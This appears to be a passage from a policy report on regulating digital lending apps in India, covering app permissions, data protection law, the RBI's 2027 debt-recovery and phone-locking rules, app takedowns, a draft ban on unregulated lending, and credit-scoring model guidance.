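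Most of the work for such a test is done. Akanji and colleagues used language models to translate national rules, including India's, into permissions, which took under two minutes for each set of rules. Some entries on their list for India should be removed. For example, it bans the permission for fingerprint unlocking, although Android checks the fingerprint itself and doesn't give it to the app. The list also leaves out reading text messages, so an inspector would have to decide whether that breaks the rules.

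### How apps get round the limits

Lenders can replace a banned source of data with a permitted one that reveals much the same thing. Call logs show whom a borrower speaks to, and are more current than an address book. In Nigeria, 26 approved apps broke the national rules without breaking Google's, and 23 of them did so by requesting call logs. An app can also make consent a formality by refusing to work unless the user grants every permission, as Akanji and colleagues saw many apps do at startup. A lender can avoid the phone's permissions entirely by asking applicants to type in friends' or relatives' numbers as referees. The RBI's ban on access doesn't cover this, though its consent and "need-based" rules do.

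To prevent substitution, the researchers propose that Google ban every permission that it or any of the national regulators already prohibits for loan apps. Of the 342 approved apps, 251 (73 per cent) would fail under that combined list. This figure overstates current violations, because 104 of the 251 comply with the individual policies that apply to them. The researchers note that several compliant apps lend without any sensitive permissions, so a lender can do business without them. The study did not test whether those lenders make equally good credit decisions.

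### The general data protection law

India's general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, applies more widely than the RBI's data rules. It covers almost any organisation that handles people's data in digital form, including unregistered lenders and foreign firms that offer services in India. A law firm's note, *RBI Introduced Digital Lending Direction, 2025* (Gandhi, 2025), presents the RBI's data rules as part of integrating lending regulation with the Act.

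The Act would make it hard for a lender to justify taking a borrower's contact list. A person's consent covers only data necessary for the stated purpose. Parliament gave the example of a telemedicine app that asks for a user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees, the consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the service doesn't need them. An unregistered lender might argue that its scoring model does need them, but it would still have to justify processing data about the people on the list, who have their own rights and for whom the borrower cannot consent.

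Most of this is not yet in force. The government published the rules under the Act in November 2025. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board, which will investigate breaches and impose penalties, took effect at once. The provisions on consent managers, registered firms through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The main duties on consent, security and deletion are due to start only in May 2027. Until then, the general law is a set of 2011 rules that protect financial and biometric data, among other kinds, but do not list phone contacts.

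Even once it is fully in force, the Act will help borrowers less than its wording on consent suggests. It exempts lenders from most of its duties when they process data to learn about a defaulter's finances and assets. The exemption would not cover messaging the defaulter's friends, but it removes much of the borrower's control over their data after a default. Penalties go to the government, so a harassed borrower will not receive compensation under the Act.

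### The recovery rules from January 2027

On 6 August 2026 the RBI published new rules on debt collection, after consulting on a revised draft in May. *RBI Issues Amendment Directions* (2026) lists nine versions for different types of lender, all taking effect on 1 January 2027. The older conduct codes apply until then.

The RBI had already forbidden much of the conduct that its new rules will forbid, as its fine on Navi for out-of-hours contact showed. The RBI's *Responsible Business Conduct Third Amendment Directions* for NBFCs (2026) make the standards more specific and require lenders to keep evidence.

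Collectors may contact a borrower only between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m., unless the borrower asks for another time, and must avoid occasions such as a bereavement or a wedding. They may discuss the debt only with the borrower or a guarantor. The RBI also lists "harsh" practices that it bans outright, including:

- posting a borrower's personal details or recordings on social media
- threatening or anonymous calls, and excessive calls or messages
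- intimidating or harassing the borrower's relatives, referees, friends or co-workers
- misleading a borrower about the size of the debt or what will happen if they do not pay

The rule on whom collectors may talk to about a debt deals most directly with the old use of contact lists. A collector who tells a borrower's sister about the debt breaks the rule, even if the call is polite and doesn't upset her. Such a breach is easier to prove than harassment, which depends on tone and frequency. But the RBI doesn't expressly forbid a collector from calling the sister only to ask where the borrower is, so the borrower would have to argue that the call intruded on the family's privacy.

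Lenders must record recovery calls and keep the recordings for six months, or longer if the matter is in court. Borrowers who complain promptly should no longer have only their word against the collector's. But six months is short for supervision, given how long the RBI took to fine Navi. Unless inspectors collect recordings early, the lender may already have lawfully deleted them.

The lender must also make sure that its targets and payments for collectors don't encourage harsh methods. The RBI does not mention loss guarantees here, although they can also encourage an LSP that collects debts to use such methods. Every lender needs a policy on compensating borrowers for losses caused by improper recovery. The RBI lets the lender decide the amounts, except for wrongful phone locks.

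**Locking phones.** Some lenders finance phones and install software that can disable the phone if the buyer stops paying. The lock partly replaces the contact list as a way to pressure borrowers who have no other assets. From January a lender may lock a device only to recover the loan that paid for it, and only if the contract clearly allows it. A lender therefore could not lock the Pune shop worker's phone over a ₹10,000 cash loan.

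The lender must give notice and wait until the loan is 30 days overdue before restricting any phone functions. It may then add restrictions gradually, but it may not block outgoing calls or apply the full set until the loan is 60 days overdue. Incoming calls, text messages, emergency functions and anything the borrower needs for work must always stay available. The work exemption could prevent most restrictions for a delivery rider, who may need maps, calls and mobile data all day.

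After the borrower pays, the lender has one hour to lift the restrictions. It owes the borrower ₹250 for each hour of wrongful locking or delay that is its fault, up to the amount of the loan. On a ₹15,000 phone loan, compensation reaches that limit after 60 hours, so the lender owes nothing more even if it wrongly keeps the phone locked for a month.

Neither the lender nor the firm providing its phone-locking software may use contacts, messages, call logs, photos or location history from the phone for recovery "or any other purpose under any circumstances". This ban is stricter than the digital-lending rules because it explicitly covers text messages and has no exception for consent.

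Business Standard's *RBI sets new loan recovery rules* (2026) warns that third-party agents could pose challenges for the new rules. The RBI has tried to anticipate this by treating any outside firm that helps recover overdue loans as a recovery agency, regardless of how the firm is described in its contract. The agency's agents need a certificate from a banking institute. NBFCs have a year to certify agents they already use, but the RBI's *Responsible Business Conduct Fourth Amendment Directions* for commercial banks (2026) contain no such grace period.

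The RBI wrote these requirements for human collectors, who can carry identity cards and pass a course. A lender that uses an automated voice system to call late payers remains liable for what the system does. It is less clear whether the system counts as a "recovery agent" whose calls the lender must record under the new rules. The ban on harsh methods is also worded as a duty on employees and agents. The RBI could settle this with a short clarification that calls by software count as calls by the lender.

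None of these rules will cover unregistered lenders, so stopping them will still depend on the police, the app stores and anyone else who can take their apps offline.

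## The public list of lending apps and the removal of unregistered ones

To avoid an unregistered lender, a borrower has to recognise its app before installing it. Since 1 July 2025, the RBI has helped by publishing a list of the apps its regulated lenders use. Removing unregistered apps is mostly the job of other authorities and Google.

### How an app gets onto the list

The RBI announced the list in August 2024. According to Mathew's *RBI to set up public repository of digital lending apps*, the RBI was responding to fake lenders that claimed to work with banks and NBFCs. Anyone can put a bank's name in an app's description, and until then borrowers had no single place to check such a claim.

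Under the RBI's 2025 Directions, each regulated lender must report every app it lends through, including its LSPs' apps and apps it shares with other lenders. Each entry lists the app's name and owner, the store or website that carries it, a link, the complaints officer's contact details and the lender's website. If an app is in two stores, the lender files two entries. The lender must also update the list when it starts or stops using an app.

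The lender's compliance officer certifies that the entries are correct and that the apps comply with all the RBI's rules, not only those on data. The RBI then publishes the entries automatically. In its press release, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) said it would do this "without any further validation check", and that the list had the "limited purpose" of helping customers verify an app's claimed link with a regulated lender. Under the Directions, a listing is not a registration, authorisation or endorsement, and lenders must ensure that nobody advertises it as one.

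| A borrower's question | Answer from the list |
|---|---|
| Does a regulated lender say it uses this app? | Yes |
| Is this the genuine copy of the app? | Yes, if the borrower opens it from the link in the entry |
| Who owns the app, and who handles complaints? | Yes, as the lender reported it |
| Has the RBI checked the app? | No |
| What do its loans cost? | No |
| Has the RBI punished the lender? | No |
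| Is an app that is missing from the list illegal? | Not necessarily |

The link is more useful than the name because an impostor can copy an app's name and logo but cannot put its copy at the genuine app's address in the store. If the shop worker in Pune searches the list only for a name, a fake with the same name will seem to be listed.

An app's absence from the list is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove the app is fake. The lender may have forgotten to report it, or may be lawful but outside the RBI's supervision, such as a state-licensed moneylender.

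The list held around 1,600 apps in July 2025, according to Outlook Money's *Borrowing Through An App?*. The number of distinct apps was probably lower, because lenders file an entry for each store and several lenders may report the same app. An unpublished RBI list from 2022 and 2023 had 442 "unique" apps, so part of the apparent growth may come from duplicate entries.

There is little public evidence about errors in the list, and the RBI's design makes them hard to find. The list relies on lenders to be honest. Most large banks have good reason to be, but a lender that rents out its registration has an incentive to be dishonest. If the list had existed before X10 Financial Services lost its registration, X10 could have certified the apps of all 31 of its service providers, and they would have appeared beside those of the country's biggest banks. The Directions also contain no procedure for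 removing the entries of a lender that loses its registration.

### How Google uses the list

Google requires loan apps in its store, the main Android store in India, to be on the RBI's list. The requirement took effect on 30 October 2025 for new apps and three months later for existing ones. The RBI, however, says it does not endorse the apps on the list.

A place on the public list is now worth money, because an NBFC willing to rent out its registration can also offer an app firm a place in the Play Store. Google also asks loan apps in India to show a valid RBI licence and disclose the banks and NBFCs behind them. That check would catch an app that invented its lender, but not one that rents the name of an NBFC with a real licence.

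Google's rules can also exclude lawful lenders. On a plain reading, a moneylender with a state licence cannot offer a loan app in the Play Store because it has no RBI licence to present. An LSP also depends on its partner lender to get listed. Google suggests that a firm missing from the list ask its partner NBFCs to add it or contact the RBI directly, but under the Directions the regulated lender files the entries.

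Indian officials have already used a list of lawful apps to decide which others to ban. The RBI sent its list of 442 apps to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in October 2022 and January 2023 "for the purpose of whitelisting", and the ministry passed it to Google. In February 2023 the ministry began blocking scores of lending apps and websites, including some established apps such as LazyPay, but it soon reversed several of the blocks. Panda reports in *MeitY only wants apps not run by regulated firms removed* that M Rajeshwar Rao, then a deputy governor of the RBI, said the bank had merely supplied a list and had not suggested banning anything.

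### From a complaint to a takedown

Suppose the shop worker borrows from an unregistered app, pays late and starts getting threats. The RBI's Ombudsman can't help with such a lender. The worker can report the app on the RBI's Sachet portal or the National Cybercrime Reporting Portal, call the cybercrime helpline (1930), or go to a police station.

The last of these is the only one that leads directly to a criminal investigation. Policing is a state matter under India's Constitution, and TaxGuru's *Growing Menace of Illegal Loan Apps* (2026), which reproduces a ministerial reply of March 2026, confirms that the states remain responsible for investigating and prosecuting these crimes. This suits cases against a moneylender who works in one town, but a loan app's borrower may be in Maharashtra, the caller in a second state, the bank account in a third and the operator abroad.

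The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), an office of the central government's Ministry of Home Affairs, runs the national portal, analyses lending apps and asks platforms to remove them, but it does not replace the state police.

| Body | What it can do about an unregistered app | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| RBI, through Sachet | Pass on complaints and warn the public | No fixed time |
| State police | Open a criminal case and trace suspects | Depends on the force |
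| I4C | Notify a platform that it must remove an app | Three hours from the notice |
| Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Order blocking under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act | After a set procedure |
| Google | Refuse or remove an app under its own policies | As soon as it decides to |
| Enforcement Directorate | Attach money and property | After a police case |

The government has two different powers under the Information Technology Act, 2000. Section 69A lets the electronics ministry order a platform or internet provider to block content on grounds such as security and public order. Rules made in 2009 set out the steps, which normally include a committee review.

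Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform loses that protection if it leaves unlawful content up after the government notifies it. I4C can therefore send Google a notice without needing a blocking order, and Google removes the app or risks liability for it. A government portal called Sahyog carries such notices to platforms, according to Webindia123's *Cyber fraud crackdown* (2026).

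The second route is much faster, but it gives a wrongly accused lender no hearing before its app is removed. When a borrower is receiving threats, the speed probably justifies skipping the hearing, provided a lawful lender can get its app restored quickly. The February 2023 blocks show that mistakes happen even under the slower procedure.

The size of the problem is hard to establish. In February 2025 a member of parliament asked whether illegal loan apps had increased manifold and driven borrowers to suicide. In its reply, *Illegal Loan Apps* (2025), India's Ministry of Finance described its policies but gave no figures. *Cyberabad Cracks Down on Loan App Frauds* (Desai, 2026) reports that police in Cyberabad, which covers part of the Hyderabad area, counted 661 victims of loan-app fraud, 506 of them men. Almost half were between 26 and 35. The count excludes people who were too ashamed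 to go to the police.

### The takedown notices of July and August 2026

I4C sent Google three notices about loan apps in the Play Store in under five weeks. Each gave Google three hours.

| Date of notice | Apps | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | Five apps | I4C ordered removal within three hours |
| 7 August 2026 | LoanOrbit, Hisab, Nexus Loan, One Fund, Credit Factor, Mobile Credit Prairie | Gone by 12 August |
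| 19 August 2026 | Horizon Cash Service, Money Score Monitor, Zelicredit | Google complied |

I4C described all 14 apps in much the same way. They posed as legitimate lenders, promised quick approval and low interest, and demanded exorbitant interest once the borrower had the money. They also collected Aadhaar and financial details and gained access to borrowers' contacts, photos and cameras. I4C attributed the apps to "transnational criminals". The July notice did not give the operators' nationality, but government sources told The Week that they were abroad and included a Chinese network (*Quick loans, hidden trap*, 2026).

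The three-hour limit comes from the rules for online platforms. Outlook Business' *I4C flags six loan apps for harvesting user data* explains that a platform must act within three hours of a court order or a "reasoned intimation" from an authorised officer. The limit doesn't cover the time before that notice, when the apps must have been running for a while, because borrowers had already taken out loans and, according to I4C, paid the inflated charges.

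I4C alleged in both August notices that the apps were "promoted through Digital Advertisement on the Google Play Store". If so, Google had both listed the apps and accepted money to advertise them. The allegation is also embarrassing for the government, which had been telling platforms to deal with illegal loan apps since at least December 2023, when the electronics ministry issued the first of two advisories. By March 2026 the government had instructed platforms to use technology to vet advertisements for loan apps run from abroad, according to Tax Heal's *Government and RBI Strengthen Measures Against Fraudulent Loan Apps*.

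I4C did not publish its evidence, and the wording barely changes from one notice to the next, so the notices may describe a type of app more than each individual app. The claim about contacts most needs checking, because either the apps got past Google's ban on reading contacts or I4C used standard language that did not fit all of them. The apps' manifests would show which is true.

By July 2026, Google's rule that every loan app in the Indian Play Store must be on the RBI's list had been in force for almost six months. The published accounts do not explain how these 14 apps were still there. A regulated lender may have put some of them on the RBI's list, which would be a serious failure of the certification system. Google may not have applied its rule properly. Or the developers may have presented the apps as something other than loan apps. "Hisab" is a Hindi word for accounts or a reckoning,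 and "Money Score Monitor" would suit a credit-score tracker. The last explanation seems the most likely for at least some of the apps, but their names are the only evidence for it.

The RBI could rule out the first explanation by checking what its list showed on the dates of the notices. An outsider searching the list now could not be sure what it showed then, because it changes automatically whenever a lender edits its entries.

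### How many loan apps the authorities have removed

In August 2026 the government told Parliament that it had blocked 3,718 mobile apps by 30 June. Mehta (2026), in *Centre Blocks 3,718 Fraudulent Apps, Saves ₹11,158 Crore From Cyber Fraud*, quotes the minister as saying that the total covers apps "including fraudulent loan apps". The minister did not say how many were loan apps.

The only official count of blocked loan apps is far smaller. *Digital Payment Frauds* (2025), from India's Ministry of Finance, put it at 87 in February 2025, all blocked under Section 69A at the Home Ministry's request. The number came up in Parliament again in December 2025, when Business Today's *87 illegal loan apps banned by the government* (2025) reported it as news, and the government repeated it in July 2026. The Section 69A total had therefore not changed in 17 months, and the 87 may largely be what remained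 of the February 2023 batch.

| Source of the figure | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, as reported to Parliament | April 2021 to July 2022 | Over 2,500 | Loan apps suspended or removed |
| Google, as reported to Parliament | September 2022 to August 2023 | Over 2,200 | Loan apps removed |
| Electronics ministry | Up to July 2026 | 87 | Loan apps blocked under Section 69A |
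| Home Ministry | Up to 30 June 2026 | 3,718 | Fraudulent apps of all kinds, under both powers |

The 87 apps are about 2 per cent of the 3,718, but the true share of loan apps could be higher. The larger figure includes removals under Section 79(3)(b), the power I4C cited in its notice of 19 August, and any number of those could be loan apps. The total excludes the 14 apps from July and August, which came after the cut-off.

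Google has removed many more loan apps than the government has blocked under Section 69A. India's Ministry of Finance told Parliament in *Illegal Loan Apps* (2024) that Google had reviewed between 3,500 and 4,000 loan apps in the first of two periods and removed over 2,500, or at least 62 per cent. Removals rose from roughly 156 a month to 183 a month in the second period, after the RBI had issued its digital-lending guidelines and Google had tightened its own rules.

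The apps also seem to have come back quickly. The Working Group counted about 1,100 loan apps in early 2021, and Google alone later removed more than 4,700 in 28 months. Some of these were probably harmless apps with missing paperwork, and some developers may have appeared in both periods. Even so, the supply of new loan apps must have been large.

The minister's other figures in August are mostly about other crimes. The government says it saved ₹11,158 crore across 32.8 lakh (3.28 million) complaints of financial fraud. That averages about ₹34,000 per complaint, several times the size of a typical instant loan.

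### Why the trade survives removal

When Google removes an app, the operator loses one way of reaching new borrowers. The removal does not cancel existing loans or delete the contact lists already on the operator's servers, so a collector can still send threats by WhatsApp. It may even leave borrowers worse off in one respect, if the app held the only record of what they had repaid.

The operator can also return under a new name, and a small calculation shows why this is profitable. On the seven-day loan used earlier to explain the APR, the borrower receives ₹3,250 and owes ₹5,000, so the operator breaks even if 65 per cent of borrowers repay. If 80 per cent repay, the money grows by 23 per cent a week before running costs, and more than doubles in four weeks. An operator who expects a takedown after a month can therefore treat the loss of the app as a business expense. On these figures,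 cutting an app's life from four weeks to one hurts the operator far more than cutting Google's response time from five days to three hours.

An Android phone can install an app from a file, called an APK, which an operator can send as a link in a message. Google's licence check, its permission rules for loan apps and the three-hour removal of a Play Store listing have no effect on apps installed this way. The Navhind Times' *Kerala cops warn against fake loan apps* (2026) reports that Kerala's police warned in July 2026 about fake loan apps that spread through social media, text messages and fake websites. On 26 August, the Home Ministry issued an advisory about malicious apps from outside the Play Store that stole money and took control of phones. Hindustan Times' *MHA issues advisory on malicious Android apps used to steal money* (2026) lists names such as "Night Play" and "Vimo", which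 do not suggest lending, but a fake lender can use the same method.

Stricter Play Store rules could push more operators towards app files shared by link. That would still be some progress, because a stranger's link reaches fewer people than an advertisement in the country's main app store, and Android warns users before they install such a file. But users who ignore the warning would have no protection from the store.

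I4C has also started to target the systems behind apps. In August 2026 it flagged at least 57 websites and databases on Firebase, Google's hosting service for app developers, over malware and theft of financial data, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *I4C widens crackdown on fraudulent loan apps*. Losing a database sets an operator back more than losing an app's name. The same approach could work against loan apps that keep borrowers' records on services that Indian authorities can reach with a notice.

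An unregistered lender abroad still has to pay out and collect rupees in India. Fraudsters commonly do this through mule accounts, which are bank accounts whose owners lend or sell the use of them. By June 2026 banks and I4C had shared details of 32.08 lakh (3.2 million) "Layer 1" mule accounts, the first to receive a victim's money, through a registry of suspects set up in September 2024. Banks had used the registry to decline transactions worth ₹25,698 crore. The government had also blocked 15.75 lakh SIM cards and 5.77 lakh handsets.

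The registry covers all kinds of fraud, but it may be the best tool against unregistered lending apps, because a new bank account is harder to get than a new app name. Borrowers can also watch for requests to repay an individual, which are a strong sign that something is wrong because a regulated lender must take app repayments into its own account. Banks will sometimes freeze innocent people's accounts. In April 2026 the government opened one channel for complaints about frozen accounts and another for returning stolen money.

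### Money-laundering cases

The Enforcement Directorate can reach further than the police because it traces the profits. Under the Prevention of Money Laundering Act, however, it can act only if the money came from another offence, such as cheating, so a bad loan alone is not enough. In practice, a police case usually comes first, as in the X10 investigation.

The agency can then attach money and property for up to 180 days, after which the attachment lapses unless a separate authority confirms it. The owner can appeal, and the agency must still prove its case in a special court. Victims generally have to wait for that court before they can claim any of the money, so attaching it while it is still in India may help them more than a conviction years later.

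The Kudos case gives some idea of how much the agency can recover. One attachment in that investigation, which also covered three other NBFCs, came to ₹86.65 crore, about 15 per cent of the ₹568 crore profit attributed to Kudos alone. It was a smaller share of the four lenders' combined profit. Other attachments may have added to the total.

Money that leaves the country is even harder to recover. The agency alleged that PC Financial Services, the NBFC behind the Cashbean app, had sent money abroad disguised as payments for software and other services. It pursued the case under foreign-exchange law, which does not require an earlier crime.

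All of these companies were registered with the RBI, probably because an Indian NBFC has directors, an office and accounts in its own name that investigators can trace. An app with no Indian lender leaves them with mule accounts, which may be empty by the time they find them. The money-laundering law therefore reinforces the RBI's sanctions on NBFCs that rent out their registrations, but does less about apps entirely outside the RBI's supervision.

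### The draft ban on unregulated lending

In its August notices, I4C had to rely on laws not written for lending. It cited provisions of the Information Technology Act on unauthorised access to computers and cheating by impersonation, and the general offence of cheating in the criminal code. It cited no offence of lending without permission. The Reserve Bank of India Act does make it an offence, punishable by one to five years in prison, for a company to do an NBFC's business without registering. But proving that offence requires showing that a company exists and that finance is its principal business, which is difficult when nobody knows who runs the app.

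In December 2024 the Ministry of Finance published a draft law to fill this gap, following the Working Group's 2021 proposal. The draft would ban anyone from lending to the public as a business, through an app or in person, unless the RBI or another regulator has authorised them or they are registered under another law. Loans to relatives would be exempt.

| Conduct | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
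| Lending in breach of the ban | Two to seven years | ₹2 lakh to ₹1 crore |
| Harassing borrowers or using unlawful means to recover a loan | Three to ten years | Also a fine |

The government would set up a public database of lenders. It would hand cases to the Central Bureau of Investigation if the lender, the borrowers or the property were in several states, or if the sums were large enough to affect the public interest.

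The draft's most important change would be to the offence. Police and I4C now have to argue that an app cheats people, which depends on what it promised and charged. Under the draft, they would need to show only that it lends and that no law permits it to. The database would also cover lenders licensed by other authorities, which the RBI's list does not, so a missing name would be better evidence that a lender is unauthorised. Transferring cases to the Central Bureau of Investigation makes sense because these lenders rarely operate in only one state.

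The draft has problems, however, because much lending in India is informal, and the exemption covers relatives but not friends, employers or a shopkeeper who regularly lends at interest. A court would have to decide whether such a person is in the "business" of lending, and the minimum sentence would be two years in prison regardless of the number of customers. If the police enforced the ban mainly against the people who are easiest to find, it would affect village lenders more than app operators, and some of the village lenders' customers would have nowhere else to borrow.

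The penalties are also aimed at people India can arrest. The maximum fine, ₹1 crore, is less than 0.2 per cent of the profit that the Enforcement Directorate attributed to Kudos, so most of the deterrent would come from prison. An operator abroad can ignore that threat unless their own government cooperates. Local staff, account-holders and company directors would still face it, so a ban might make them harder to recruit.

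A narrower ban could avoid much of the harm. Parliament could limit the heaviest penalties to lending through an app or website, or to lenders with more than a certain number of borrowers, and leave small face-to-face lenders to the states' moneylending laws. This would be less simple than a single rule but would match the problem that prompted the draft.

The ministry took comments on the draft until 13 February 2025. On 11 February, it listed for Parliament the government's measures against unauthorised loan apps and did not mention the draft. Ministers' replies in 2026 describe the RBI's list, awareness campaigns and blocking under the Information Technology Act. The draft does not appear to have become law.

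## Rules for credit-scoring models, from the 2021 proposals to the December 2026 guidance

Registered and unregistered lenders both use software to decide who gets a loan, but the RBI can inspect only the registered ones. Its Working Group proposed standards for that software in 2021. The RBI set those proposals aside for further study, wrote a few narrower duties into its digital-lending rules, and issued guidance on all kinds of models on 3 December 2026. The guidance is detailed, but it probably isn't binding, and it doesn't entitle borrowers to reasons when they are refused a loan.

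### From data to a decision

A credit-scoring model starts with past loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. Developers give it facts about each earlier borrower, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and it finds the combination that best separates people who repaid from people who did not. In logistic regression, a simple and common method, each fact x has a weight w, and the estimated probability of default is:

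p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Lenders usually convert p into a score that rises as the risk falls. Newer machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible method, often hundreds of small decision trees. They can predict better, but they have no short list of weights for an inspector to read.

The lender still has to choose a cut-off (the lowest score it will accept) and a price. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the one-month loan used earlier to explain the APR, on which the borrower receives ₹9,700 and repays ₹10,300. The model sorts them into five groups of 200, with default rates of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The lender earns ₹600 from each borrower who repays and loses ₹9,700 on each who does not. These figures ignore its running costs and any money it recovers later.

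| Groups approved | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | +₹78,800 |
| Best two | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | +₹95,800 |
| Best three | 600 | 34 | 5.7% | +₹9,800 |
| Best four | 800 | 74 | 9.3% | −₹282,200 |
| All five | 1,000 | 154 | 15.4% | −₹986,200 |

The lender makes the most money by lending to two groups, because it loses money on any group with a default rate above about 5.8 per cent. Raising the cut-off to lend to two groups instead of three avoids 20 defaults, but it also turns away 180 people who would have repaid. The lender never finds out that they would have repaid, because it made them no loans. If its model is too harsh on some kind of applicant, the lender therefore doesn't collect the data that would correct the model.

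The lender could instead charge the third group more. To break even on them, it would have to charge about ₹1,080 per loan rather than ₹600, which would raise the APR from 74 to about 133 per cent.

A default loss guarantee also changes the lender's best cut-off. If an LSP covers losses up to 5 per cent of the money lent, the lender makes ₹300,800 from three groups and ₹231,600 from two, before paying the LSP. It now prefers to also lend to the third group, although the model and the applicants are the same, so an inspector who examined only the model would miss the change.

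### What alternative data adds

Many applicants have little or no record at a credit bureau. Lenders call them "thin file" applicants (International Banker, *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable*, 2026). A model that relies on bureau records cannot distinguish the good risks among them from the bad. Alternative data is information from outside those records, such as bank transactions, mobile top-ups and utility bills.

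Suppose everyone in the third group above has a thin file. Their bank transactions might let the model divide them into 125 people with a default rate of 4 per cent and 75 with a rate of 20 per cent. The group still has 20 defaults, but the lender can now make money on the 125. Of these, 120 will repay a loan they could not have had before. The other 75 still get no loan, although 60 of them would have repaid one.

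The gain from new data depends on whether it separates borrowers who will repay from those who won't, which a lender can check only against actual repayments. The RBI's and Google's bans on reading phone data rule out some sources, but a lender can still use bank records and bills with the applicant's consent.

### The proposals of 2021 and their fate

The Working Group proposed that regulated lenders base their underwriting algorithms on "extensive, accurate and diverse data to rule out any prejudices". It also wanted the algorithms to be auditable, so that an auditor could identify the minimum lending standards and any potentially discriminatory factors in who gets credit and at what price. It proposed that digital lenders adopt "ethical AI", with aims including transparency, impartiality and privacy.

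The call for audits was more useful than the data standard, because someone could have checked whether a lender complied. The data standard was too ambitious, because diverse data can reduce prejudice but can't rule it out. A lender has repayment records only for the people it chose to lend to. "Ethical AI" was a list of aims with no way to test whether a lender met them. The RBI's summary includes transparency among those aims, but no duty to explain a decision to the applicant.

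In August 2022 the RBI accepted both proposals in principle but wanted to examine them further, and gave no date. It acted at once on two smaller points about lending decisions, and had made both stricter by the time of its 2025 Directions.

| Subject | Decision of August 2022 | 2025 Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower's age, occupation and income | Lenders "may" record them | Lenders must obtain them before any loan and keep them for audit |
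| Automatic rise in a credit limit | Only with the borrower's consent each time | Only after a request from the borrower, which the lender must evaluate and keep |
| Data quality and auditability of algorithms | Further study | No rule |
| Discrimination in credit and pricing | Further study | No general rule; consistent treatment in apps that compare lenders |
| Ethical AI | Further study | No rule |

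With the borrower's income on file, an inspector can see that a lender gave ₹50,000 to someone earning ₹8,000 a month. But the three required facts don't include the score, the cut-off or the reasons for the decision. The duty also applies "before extending any loan", so a lender could argue that it need not keep records on applicants it refused, and without those records nobody can test whether the refusals were fair.

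The rule on credit limits matters because many lenders rescore existing customers as new repayment data comes in, and software could raise their limits without anyone asking. Under the 2022 version, an app could get consent with one tap on a pop-up. Now the borrower has to request an increase. An app can still prompt people to ask, but the lender must at least evaluate each request.

### Apps that compare several lenders

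The closest the RBI has come to a binding fairness rule for algorithms concerns LSPs that work with more than one lender. Since 1 November 2025, each of those lenders has had to make sure that the LSP:

- follows "a consistent approach for similarly placed borrowers and products" when it matches people with lenders
- documents its matching method and every later change to it
- names the lenders that did not match, as well as showing the offers from those that did
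- displays the offers without bias and without "dark patterns", meaning design tricks that steer people towards a choice they would not otherwise make

If two shop workers with the same income and repayment record each ask for ₹10,000 on an app with five partner lenders, the app cannot show one of them all five offers and the other only the most expensive. It also cannot hide the cheapest offer behind an extra screen, or make the button for a favoured lender look like the only way to continue.

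Consistency is a limited form of fairness, however. An app that always matched people from certain districts with expensive lenders would be consistent. The RBI has not defined "similarly placed", so an LSP could argue that people in different districts are not similarly placed. The documentation would help an inspector judge that argument, but the LSP doesn't have to publish it.

Borrowers learn a little about refusals from the duty to name unmatched lenders. The worker in Pune would learn that three of the five lenders made no offer, but not why, or whether the app or the lender had made the decision. In an app with only one lender, the worker wouldn't learn even that, because the matching rules don't apply.

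### The 2024 draft and the FREE-AI committee

The RBI returned to the subject of algorithms on 5 August 2024 with a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024). The RBI had recently warned NBFCs against relying too heavily on algorithmic credit models, according to the Lokmat Times. The draft covered any quantitative method that a bank, NBFC or other lender used to choose borrowers, score them, set prices or estimate losses.

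The text would have required a committee of the lender's board to approve each credit model and any later change to its inputs or assumptions. Results had to be "consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable". Someone independent of the model's developers had to validate it before use and at least once a year, and look for bias or discrimination. The RBI could also send its own experts to test a model, including one the lender had bought. New models had to comply within three months and existing ones within six.

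The RBI never put the draft into force. In December 2024, while the draft was still pending, the RBI appointed the FREE-AI committee to advise on how financial firms should use AI. The name is short for "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence". The *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework*, published in August 2025, found that 127 of the 612 supervised firms surveyed, about 21 per cent, were using or developing AI. That figure covers every use, including chatbots and fraud detection, so the share using AI to decide on loans must have been lower. Older statistical scorecards may not count as AI, but they can also refuse people automatically.

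### The draft of June 2026 and its critics

On 24 June 2026 the RBI published a new draft and gave the public a month to comment. The RBI (2026) explained that it had widened the subject from credit models to all models because regulated firms now used them in many more parts of their business. Its press release lists 11 types of institution, including credit bureaus, which the 2024 draft had left out. This matters for app lending because many lenders use a bureau's score as an input to their own scores.

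The RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), defines a model broadly. For example, a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices is a model if the lender uses the result to set what customers pay, whatever the lender calls it. This stops a lender from escaping scrutiny by describing its scoring software as a simple tool.

The reaction was mostly favourable. *The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles*, by Chartis Research, a firm that analyses risk technology, calls the framework one of the most comprehensive from any banking regulator. *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), by the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, approved of a safeguard against "gaming the system" that stops lenders from using a model's simplicity to offset its importance when they rate its risk. It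 also noted that the draft left some matters open, including how far the definition of a model extends and how much less a small firm may do than a large one.

Under the draft, each lender sets its own threshold for how explainable a model must be, with a higher threshold for models that strongly affect customers. A lender that cannot fully explain a model may still use it with extra testing, monitoring and limits, an exception the 2024 draft did not have. DSCI therefore overstated the rule when it described explainability as "a hard requirement".

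The draft covers fintechs only if they are registered with the RBI, though the law firm AMLEGALS lists "fintechs" among the firms covered. The draft would affect an unregistered seller of scoring models only through the lenders that use its models.

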